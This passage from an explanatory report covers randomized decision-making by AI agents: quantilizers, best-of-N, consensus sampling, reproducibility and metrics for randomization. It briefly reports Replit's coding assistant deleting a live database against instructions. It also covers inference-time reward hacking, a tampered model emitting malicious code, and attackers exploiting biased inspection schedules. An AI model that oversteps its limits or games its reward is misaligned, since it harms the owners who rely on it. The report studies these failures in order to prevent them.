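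The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, though it then performs somewhat worse. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, and each decision's score under the base is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the agent quantilizes the decisions separately with q = 1/8, they average 0.94, but some harms can become 64 times as likely as under the base. If it draws from the best eighth of all pairs of decisions instead, they average 0.83, and no harm becomes more than eight times as likely.

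Some loss of performance is unavoidable, because the limit applies to successes as well as disasters. If a person imitating ordinary research would find a cure for some disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most one time in 100 million. Lowering q loosens this limit, but according to *Embedded Agency*, doing so seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the example with three answers, someone who watched only the average score would keep lowering q, because the score rises from 0.621 to 0.624 and then to 0.64 as q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.02. Over the same steps, the average quality falls from 0.88 to 0.80 and then to 0.4.

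It is also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. MIRI points out that handing a task over to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a sensible base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. If the base distribution consists of what human engineers do, and they often build maximizers, quantilizing offers little protection against this.

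### Later work on limited optimization

Language models make it easy to approximate a quantilizer, since a base model can supply the trusted distribution. In best-of-N, a common method, the base model drafts N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The agent can give a harmful answer only if one of the N drafts is harmful, so any given harm is at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. With ten drafts, this limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

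With thousands of drafts, the limit has little effect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) tested up to 8,192 drafts on school mathematics problems with an imperfect reward model. With that many drafts, picking the highest-scoring one lowered accuracy. A more pessimistic method, which accepts drafts at random and has a setting that limits how strongly it favors high scores, did significantly better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also recommends pessimism in choosing among drafts, because picking the highest-scoring one is the best strategy only if the reward model is perfect.

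*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the typical bad case, strengthening the selection raises true quality up to a threshold and then lowers it. Because true quality has a single peak, developers who can measure it on some examples can search for the right number of drafts. A quantilizer's designers could choose q in the same way, though tests on a few thousand examples would probably miss a one-in-a-million harm.

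Developers more often limit optimization with the penalty described earlier, which keeps a trained model close to its starting version. The resulting policy is stochastic, but it has no fixed limit like the quantilizer's. In the example with three answers, a model trained with β = 20 gives answer 3 about 5 percent of the time. If that answer scored 2 instead of 0.64, the model would give it almost every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still give it 20 percent of the time because it uses only the ranking of the answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in the reward do more damage as the penalty gets weaker, and shows that averaging several reward models reduces the damage.

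Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address the question of where trust comes from. Their method uses several models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks one of the models at random and has it draft an answer. It then calculates how likely each model was to produce that answer, and accepts the draft with probability

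(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose someone has tampered with one of three models so that half its answers to a certain prompt contain a particular piece of malicious code. The other two would each produce that code one time in a million. With s = 2, the method accepts the code about six times in a million when the tampered model proposes it. With R = 10, the chance that the method outputs the code is at most one in 100,000. The method always accepts an answer that all three models are equally likely to give. Because it uses only the probabilities the models assign to an answer, it can stop harms that no inspection of the answer would reveal.

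The method sometimes gives no answer. If the models overlap enough for each round to succeed 30 percent of the time, ten rounds will all fail about 3 percent of the time. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are so many ways to word the same reply. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so a hidden message could still leak gradually over many calls. It offers no protection if all the models are unsafe.

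## The case for predictable agents

A quantilizer's guarantee limits how often an agent does harm, but nobody can tell in advance which uses will be harmful. Engineers in some fields demand more predictability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that flight software and nuclear reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, because a good average is not enough when individual results vary widely. They count consistency as one of four parts of an AI agent's reliability.

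### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two customers complain about the same late delivery, and the company's support agent refunds one and refuses the other. The second customer can object that nothing about her case explains the difference. As Rabanser and colleagues note, inconsistent approvals and denials erode trust, and an agent that takes a different route each time is harder to audit.

Her objection is decisive because refunds are not scarce, neither customer is trying to outguess the agent, and a policy that entitles one of them to a refund entitles both. The objection is weaker when two people have equal claims to one kidney, since they cannot both have it. Treating like cases alike then means giving each person the same chance of receiving it.

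Random decisions are harder to explain and to appeal. Under a fixed rule, an official can tell a rejected applicant which fact counted against her, and an appeal panel can correct a mistake and rerun the case. If an agent drew lots and kept no record of the draw, the panel could not tell whether a different result in the rerun came from the correction or from chance.

People can still appeal a randomized decision if the decision-maker publishes the probabilities and records the draw. Suppose a training program gives each applicant a chance of admission based on a score, and admits those whose random number between 0 and 1 falls below that chance. An applicant with a 30 percent chance draws 0.35 and is rejected. On appeal, the panel finds that the office overlooked a qualification that would have raised her chance to 40 percent. Since 0.35 is below 0.4, the panel should admit her. If she had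 drawn 0.71, the mistake would have made no difference. She can challenge the facts, the odds and the conduct of the draw, but nobody can tell her why she drew 0.35, and some people will find that hard to accept.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A deterministic system can also make arbitrary decisions. Suppose a bank trains two models on the same data to predict who will repay a loan, changing only the random seed. Each model predicts correctly for 90 of the same 100 applicants. If their mistakes fall on different people, the models disagree about 20 applicants. The bank has no reason to prefer either model, so whether each of those 20 applicants gets a loan depends on an arbitrary choice.

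*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on this problem. It defines two models as exhibiting multiplicity if they perform about equally well on every measure the developer uses but differ by more than some threshold in another way that matters, such as their predictions about individuals. Some of the choices that lead to one model instead of another are deliberate, some follow convention, and others, like the random seed, are arbitrary.

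Equally good models can produce conflicting explanations as well as conflicting predictions. According to Ganesh and colleagues, their explanations often differ on which facts mattered most, which can confuse doctors who use the models to make a diagnosis. Advice to rejected applicants may also stop being valid. A bank might tell an applicant that she would qualify if she paid off a credit card, then replace its model with an equally accurate one under which she still wouldn't qualify after paying it off.

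Researchers disagree about whether this is wrong and what to do about it. Jain and colleagues cite Hsu and Calmon for the view that simply picking one of several equally good models is unfair, and they share the concern about fairness but argue for more randomness in allocating some scarce goods. Cooper and colleagues would reduce the disagreement between models by changing the training so that predictions vary less, or by making no prediction about some people. Roth and colleagues would keep revising the models until they agree about individuals. Ganesh and colleagues think that disagreement between models can do harm in medicine and law but is not always bad. They use "randomness" to mean arbitrariness that someone controls on purpose.

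Making the bank's chosen model fully repeatable would not help the 20 applicants. The bank picked one seed for everyone, so an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses will be refused again if she reapplies with the same details. A lottery also relies on chance, but somebody has to choose its odds and can give reasons for them. When the decision is a diagnosis and nothing is scarce, a lottery is no better than an arbitrary model. The doctor should treat disagreement between models as a sign that she needs more information.

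### Rare failures at scale

Another argument for predictable agents is that tests should show how they will behave in use. If an agent takes an action with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per use has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 uses, and it is almost certain to appear in 100,000. A test of 1,000 uses would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

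Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Some queries are also much riskier than others. If query i leads to a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

If 9,999 queries each carry a one-in-a-million risk and one carries a 10 percent risk, the total risk is about 11 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the one query. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how the largest probabilities in a small test grow with the number of queries, and extend the trend. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to certify that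 a risk is below an exact limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste auditors' effort.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests provide little evidence about how often a behavior will occur in use. The researchers took recent conversations and replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts made this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method cannot measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 10 percent chance of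 appearing in a million simulated ones and a 63 percent chance of appearing in ten million real ones.

Sampling makes testing harder because a model can occasionally give a harmful answer even when its most likely answer is safe, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, one test per prompt would be enough. But users rarely send the exact prompts developers tested, and Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

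A deterministic agent can therefore have rare failures too. If it fails on one request in 10,000 and users' requests are independent, the same formula applies. Its failures are easier to find and fix because they happen every time someone sends the same request, but until someone fixes them, they affect everyone who sends it.

Deliberate randomization doesn't have to make testing much harder. If an agent chooses between two actions with specified probabilities, testers can force each action and examine what follows, without waiting for the rarer one to occur. They still need repeated runs to catch unplanned variation. For agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before those runs begin.

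### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always take its highest-scoring token, but this does not make an agent repeatable on an ordinary server, as the 80 different replies about Richard Feynman show. The server's load can change the order in which it adds numbers, which affects rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,008 would round to 1,010. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is ahead, and all the later text depends on that token.

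Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, the preprint of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). At one point where two answers diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in the other. A small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. This amounts to fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

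Repeatable text is possible, but it takes more computation. Thinking Machines Lab's method lengthened one job from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which reduces the extra computation by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, accepts that identical outputs are achievable with trade-offs.

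An agent can behave differently from run to run even when its model is perfectly repeatable. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list several sources of variation besides token sampling and the server's arithmetic. The agent may retrieve different documents, the software around it may time out and retry, or a database may have changed since the last run. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the sampling. Small differences can also grow, for example if a few different tokens lead a support agent to escalate a case instead of looking up the order.

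Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models attempt each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar test in which one coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so the overall score did not show how unpredictable the agent was on individual scenarios. The arguments for predictability apply fully to this variation, because nobody chose it and it serves no purpose.

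### Draws that others can check

An agent can randomize its actions and still be repeatable, because the same model, prompt and seed reproduce the same random draws. Hydari and Iqbal add that the hardware must also round numbers the same way each time.

Investigators can replay an incident if someone logged the seed and everything else the run depended on. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, the action the software took, the tool results, and any retries or safety checks. The replay has to use the recorded tool results, because a live web page may have changed.

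Reproducing results is difficult when someone else runs the model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five were fit to run, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of any of them.

A randomizer outside the model makes the draw much easier to check. If the log contains the options, their probabilities and the number drawn, anyone can confirm, without running the model, which action should have followed. If the model chose the probabilities, investigators still need a record of how it chose them.

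A log is not much use to someone who distrusts the people who keep it. An office could draw again and again until its favorite won, and record only the last draw. Verifiable public randomness prevents this:

1. The office publishes a numbered list of applicants, their odds, and the rule that turns a random number into a list of winners.
2. It commits to using a number that does not exist yet, such as the one that a public randomness service will release at noon on Friday.
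3. After noon, anyone can apply the rule to that number and check the winners.

The insurance auditor needs a different method, because claimants must not learn her selection before she has finished. She can pick a long secret seed and publish a fingerprint of it, which is a code that anyone can calculate from the seed but nobody can feasibly reverse. She then combines the seed with a public random number released after the fingerprint to determine which claims she checks. Once she has finished, she reveals the seed so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint and recalculate the selection. She can't switch seeds because the new one wouldn't match the fingerprint, and she can't choose a seed that spares her friends because she doesn't know the public number in advance. She could still refuse to reveal the seed, but everyone would notice.

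### Actions that should never be in the draw

Even a fair and verifiable draw can select a terrible action if that action is among the options. An agent should therefore randomize only among options that would each be acceptable to choose without a draw. The auditor can defend either checking a particular claim or leaving it unchecked. A kidney lottery also meets this standard, even though nobody can reverse the result, because it would be acceptable for either patient to get the kidney.

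Unacceptable actions should have a probability of zero, because even a very small probability adds up over many decisions. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a customer database, there is a 63 percent chance that it will delete at least one on the first day. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could have an excellent average. They treat safety as a set of hard constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

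By this standard, an agent should never give a positive probability to:

- seriously harming someone
- destroying data or property without permission
- exposing personal data
- spending money, changing records or using access that nobody has authorized
- disabling its monitoring, falsifying its logs or otherwise evading oversight

An agent may delete a database because its owner asked it to, but not because a random draw selected that action.

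Token sampling cannot guarantee that a forbidden action has zero probability, because the temperature formula gives every token a positive probability. Top-k sampling, a common setting, keeps only the k most likely tokens and gives the others zero probability, but a harmful action can consist entirely of likely tokens. Developers should therefore remove forbidden actions from the agent's options before it picks one at random. Hydari and Iqbal also recommend checking every action and its details before the software carries it out, which can catch a forbidden action that the model produces anyway.

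Likewise, designers of quantilizers should first set the base probability of every forbidden action to zero, which makes the limit γ(a)/q zero as well.

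## How to measure whether an agent randomizes well

The insurance auditor could ask an AI agent to check a random 10 percent of claims. The agent could hit that target by checking every tenth claim, or every claim whose number ends in 7, but claimants could exploit either pattern. Evaluators therefore need several measures, each of which catches a different failure.

### Distance from the target

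The simplest measure is the absolute error, |f − p|, where p is the target probability of an action and f is the share of draws in which the agent took it. If the agent checks 14 percent of claims instead of the target 10 percent, its error is 4 percentage points.

Even a perfect randomizer rarely has an error of zero. Over n independent draws, f typically misses p by about one standard error, which is

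√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the true rate p is one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 draws and 0.5 points for 10,000. The observed rate f falls within two standard errors of p about 95 percent of the time. So 58 heads in 100 flips are only weak evidence against a fair coin, but 5,800 in 10,000 leave no real doubt that the coin is biased. Foster reports each model's average error next to the error an exact randomizer would have shown, which was about 2.5 points with 120 decisions per target and 1.3 points with 480.

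Testing whether an agent randomizes a rare action well requires a large sample. If the target is 1 percent, a perfect randomizer has a 37 percent chance of never taking the action in 100 draws. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked models to pick a random 1 percent of 1,008 customer requests for human review. A perfect randomizer would have only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of picking none of them.

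With more than two options, evaluators can use the total variation distance between the target P and the agent's observed distribution Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If an agent should order from three restaurants 33, 50 and 17 percent of the time but does so 43, 50 and 7 percent of the time, the distance between the two distributions is 0.1, meaning that one order in ten would have to change to match the target.

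The KL divergence looks at ratios instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

An agent that picks heads 49 percent of the time instead of 50 has an absolute error of 1 percentage point and a divergence of 0.0002. An agent that should include a flood in 1 percent of its scenarios but never does has the same absolute error, but its divergence is infinite. Divergence therefore suits a planner who needs to see the floods. But in a test of 100 draws, even a perfect randomizer has a 37 percent chance of producing no floods, which would also make its measured divergence infinite.

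The order of P and Q also affects the divergence. If the target is 50–50 and the agent's choices split 90–10, the divergence is 0.51 in one order and 0.37 in the other. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that reversing the order could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people well.

### A benchmark of known distributions

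More draws reduce the noise in a measurement but not the agent's bias. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) describes the expected error over N separate requests as a fixed bias plus noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The paper also tests models by requesting 1,000 numbers in a single reply. This is a different test because the model can see its earlier numbers and make up for values it has drawn too rarely, but its draws then depend on one another.

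*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 448 problems covering 40 probability distributions. Some problems name the distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different chances of failure, and the answer is one possible number of failures. The rest include short programs with random output and lists to shuffle.

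The model answers each problem 100 times in separate calls. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. For every value, the test compares the share of each set at or below that value and records the largest gap. The model fails the problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. Its score, KS@100, is the share of problems it passes.

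This test is lenient because, with these sample sizes, the gap has to exceed about 22 percentage points for a model to fail. A model asked to flip a fair coin could answer "heads" 70 times out of 100 and still pass. Passing a problem is therefore weak evidence that a model randomizes well, though a low score is strong evidence of failure. The number of draws also matters, since any model that draws only once passes every problem.

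For shuffled lists, the benchmark scores only which item comes first. A model that moved a random item to the front and left the others in order would pass, although it would produce only three of the six possible orders of three items.

### Patterns over time

An agent that alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips shows heads exactly half the time, so its absolute error is zero, but an observer can predict each flip from the one before. Measuring how often the agent switches reveals this pattern. Independent draws with probability p of heads switch from one flip to the next with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent for a fair coin, while the alternating agent switches every time.

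A runs test uses the same idea. A run is an unbroken string of identical results. If n flips contain n₁ heads and n₂ tails, independent draws produce an average of

1 + 2n₁n₂ / n

runs. With 50 of each, the average is 51 and the standard deviation is about 5. The alternating agent has 100 runs, almost ten standard deviations too many. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails make 2 runs, which is too few by the same amount.

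An agent that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails has 50 runs in 100 flips, so it passes the runs test even though its choices are completely predictable. Evaluators can catch this pattern by trying to predict each choice from the previous two or three and checking whether they beat chance on new data.

Totals can also be too regular. If an agent should take an action a third of the time, ten independent draws will select it exactly three times in only 26 percent of sequences. Foster found that two models that could see their earlier choices selected it exactly three times in more than 80 percent of their sequences, because they were filling a quota. An opponent who kept count could then predict the last few choices.

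### Agreement between copies

Two copies that choose independently, each taking an action with probability p, make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two agents independently take an action with probability p, they make the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50 percent for a fair coin but 82 percent when p is 10 percent. Two agents that each audit 10 percent of claims may therefore be choosing independently even if they make the same decision on about 82 percent of claims, but they almost certainly aren't if they make the same decision on all of them.

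Ezaki and colleagues measured what this kind of dependence costs a group. Four copies each decided whether to participate in a task, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the share that participated and a target q. If each participates independently with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)/4 + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance and the second from bias. When p and q are both 1/3, the loss is 0.056. If the four copies always made the same choice, the first term would be four times as large and the loss would be 0.222, even though each copy still participated a third of the time.

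### Irrelevant features of the prompt

Foster's game showed that a model can look random even when it always picks the first option listed. If the options are J and F, and half the prompts list them in reverse order, the model will pick each letter half the time.

| Order in the prompt | Chooses J | Chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| J, F | 100% | 0% |
| F, J | 0% | 100% |
| Both orders pooled | 50% | 50% |

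Evaluators should therefore calculate the rates separately for each version of the prompt. The effect of order is the rate of choosing J when it comes first minus the rate when it comes second. Here the effect is 100 percentage points, and for an agent that ignores order it is 0.

Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters and swapping both their meanings and their order. A chi-square test then checked whether a single probability could explain all 12 results. It adds up

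(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

over all the counts. With 40 replies for each order in the table, the total is 80, and chance alone would push it above 3.8 only 5 percent of the time. If the model picked the first option 60 percent of the time, the total would be only about 3.2, so a test this small could easily miss the bias.

An agent can also base its choice on an ID number. Ezaki and colleagues suspected two such rules, acting when the number is low and acting when it is divisible by 3. They chose 64 ID numbers so that the two rules agreed on half of them and disagreed on the rest. A rule's effect is the rate at which the agent acts when the rule predicts action, minus the rate at which it acts when the rule doesn't. The effect is 1 if the agent always follows the rule and 0 if it ignores the rule. In their audit test, one model picked close to the right share of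 requests for review but chose mostly those with the lowest ID numbers, so a sender who could choose an ID number could avoid review by choosing a high one.

Such tests catch only patterns in the features that someone thought to examine, and searching the results afterwards can turn up false patterns. Ezaki and colleagues spotted a possible rule based on the last part of the ID number, but it failed when they tested it on new requests.

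### What an opponent could gain

The cost of a biased choice depends on the payoffs. Let U(b) be the opponent's average payoff from action b against the agent's policy, and let v be the most the opponent could get against the best policy. The agent's exploitability is

max_b U(b) − v.

In matching pennies, the value of the game, v, is 0, so an agent that shows heads 60 percent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 units per round. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) divides exploitability by the range of the payoffs to compare games with different stakes.

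Evaluators usually have only a sample of the agent's choices, which can make a perfect randomizer look exploitable. In 100 flips of a fair coin, one side usually comes up a few more times than the other. An opponent who chose a reply after seeing the flips, and then counted the winnings on those same flips, would appear to gain about 0.08 units per round. Foster avoids this by splitting the sample:

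1. Divide the replies to each prompt into two halves at random.
2. Use the first half to find the opponent's most profitable action.
3. Calculate what that action earns against the second half.

Against a fair coin, the opponent's average gain is zero. If an agent instead shows 31 heads in the first 50 flips and 29 in the second 50, the opponent uses the first 50 to choose tails for the rest, because it wins when the two sides differ. It then wins 29 rounds and loses 21, for an average gain of 0.16 units per round.

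The estimate tends to be too low, because a small first half can point to the wrong action. Foster therefore also calculated limits on the gain of an opponent who knows the exact probabilities. For one model the split-sample gain was slightly below zero, but the data could not rule out a gain of 14 percent for the better-informed opponent. Splitting the replies at random also discards their order, so an agent that alternates between actions would look unexploitable.

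In larger games, evaluators can train a program to beat the agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for an AI player of Liar's Poker, keeping the player's policy fixed while the opponent learns. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since a better opponent might win more.

### Variety without a known target

Nobody knows the right probabilities for a request such as "Tell me a joke", and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) notes that supplying them for open-ended questions is difficult. Evaluators can still measure how varied the answers are. One measure is the entropy,

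H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of replies that give answer i. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of answers, which is 4 for four equally common answers.

If one answer makes up 88 percent of replies and twelve others make up 1 percent each, the effective number of answers is 1.9, almost the same as for two equally common answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues therefore interpret the effective number together with the share of the most common answer in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

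The result also depends on what counts as a different answer. Measures based on wording count two versions of the same joke as different. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead calculates entropy over groups of replies that share an idea. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two replies as different if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. It counts the distinct answers among ten replies to each of 1,100 prompts, using a classifier that agreed with human judgments on 79 percent of test pairs.

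Even a model that chose uniformly among ten jokes would average only 6.5 distinct ones in ten replies. And a model can raise its count with bad answers, so Zhang and colleagues also score usefulness. They assume that a user who has read one reply asks for another with probability c = 0.8. If reply i has quality uᵢ, or 0 if it repeats an earlier one, the score is

Σᵢ cⁱ⁻¹uᵢ / Σᵢ cⁱ⁻¹.

Three different replies of quality 8 score 8. If the second repeats the first, the score falls to 5.4.

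Some measures compare texts without sorting them, using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 requests. The average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was usually above 0.8, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that replies to the same request are bound to be similar because they share a topic and a style. When they compared replies with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. It is unknown whether people repeat themselves as much. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few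 human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparison with survey answers

Surveys do provide a target, the distribution of people's answers. Total variation works well for unordered options such as political parties. For answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far the answers have to move. If Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the shares of people and of model replies at or below answer i, the distance is

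Σᵢ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|.

Suppose a model wrongly moves 10 percent of replies from "strongly agree" to another point on a five-point scale. The distance is 0.1 if they move to "agree" and 0.4 if they move to "strongly disagree", but the total variation is 0.1 in both cases. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both measures.

These distances mean little without a baseline. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split human respondents into random halves and found a distance of 0.05 between the halves on one questionnaire. The distance between people and models averaged 0.19. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), giving every answer equal probability scores about 0.2, and the best achievable score is about 0.1.

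A model can match how a population answers each question but still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a population wants lower taxes and lower spending, and the other half wants higher taxes and higher spending. If a model draws each answer independently, the answers to each question will still split about 50–50, but about half of its simulated people will hold a combination of views that nobody in the population holds.

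### Whether the agent chose to randomize

An agent's output can vary for reasons other than a decision to randomize, such as token sampling, rounding on the server or confusion. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) points out that variety can come from a model failing in many ways. Across seven models, Abaskohi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers and KS@100. Seven models are too few to distinguish this correlation from zero, but the model with the most distinct answers had the lowest KS@100.

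An agent that checks 10 percent of claims by mistake would still match the auditor's 10 percent target. Evaluators can detect this by changing the situation so that the target changes. If the target for large claims rises to 30 percent, an agent that randomizes on purpose should check more of them, while one that checks claims by mistake will still check 10 percent.

If the agent has a randomizer, evaluators can also compare each action with the number drawn. With a target of 30 percent, the agent might check a claim whenever the number is below 0.3. Foster also accepted checking when the number is at least 0.7, because the probability is the same. With a 1 percent target, the agent should act on only one ordinary draw in a hundred, so Ezaki and colleagues set half of the draws below the threshold to test both outcomes equally often.

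An agent that can correctly act on a random number it is given may still not know when to randomize. Evaluators can test this by making the randomizer optional and including decisions that should not be randomized. An agent that used it to choose between the doctor's two migraine drugs would fail, even if it carried out every draw correctly.

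## Whether language models can randomize when asked

Language models fail most consistently at the last of the three steps in randomizing a decision, which is drawing from the probabilities. This step is also the easiest to fix.

### Following stated probabilities

In the simpler of Foster's two tasks, the prompt states the probability with which the model should choose each of two letters. The six models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three that anyone can download and run: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

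When one letter had a higher probability, the models almost always chose it. With reasoning turned on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so in every reply, Luna in all but 6 of 960, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. Always choosing the likelier letter, and splitting the fifty-fifty target perfectly, would give an average error of 15.4 percentage points over Foster's nine targets. The models' errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 points, so they did no better than this fixed rule.

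Reasoning made some models worse at randomizing. Qwen's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. An immediate answer is a single randomly sampled token, but a model that reasons first has usually chosen a letter before it writes its answer.

Yang and Zhang saw the same pattern in eight earlier models. When the prompt asked for a 1 with probability 49 percent and a 0 otherwise, the models answered 0 nearly every time. This happened even when a model strongly preferred the less likely word. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored "sun" over "moon" when each should have come up half the time, but it never chose "sun" when the target for that word dropped to 49 percent.

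The token scores behind such choices show why temperature cannot fix them. For some targets, Jang and colleagues found that the top score in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was more than 14 points above the next. To turn that gap into a 70–30 split, the temperature T would have to satisfy

exp(14 / T) = 70 / 30,

which makes T about 17. The highest setting OpenAI allows is 2. Yet the model's average total variation distance from the target was only 0.03 when it described a distribution, compared with 0.52 when it drew from one.

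An attacker could exploit this failure. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Against a perfect randomizer, an attacker who picks one server succeeds 75 percent of the time. But every model inspected at least one server in no more than 3.4 percent of 1,024 calls. An attacker who noticed this and targeted the least-inspected server would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

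Models do badly on more complicated distributions too. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, making 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models failed a statistical test on all 15, and the eleventh passed on one. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six.

The same failure affected ordinary writing tasks. When Zhao and colleagues asked for quiz questions with the correct answer spread evenly across positions A to D, one model put it at C 55 percent of the time and at A less than 5 percent of the time. When they asked for descriptions of people that matched US census figures, GPT-4o included no Hispanic people, although the target was 20 percent.

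Abaskohi and colleagues report that the best model on UnpredictaBench, the benchmark with the lenient test, passed 33 percent of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent. Reasoning raised the scores of four models by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. One of these models produced a wide range of values in its reasoning but repeatedly gave the same number as its answer. Higher temperatures helped more, raising the best model's score on text and code problems from 5 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to 40 percent at 1.2.

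### What models use in place of dice

Without a source of random numbers, a model falls back on habits, its earlier answers or details of the prompt.

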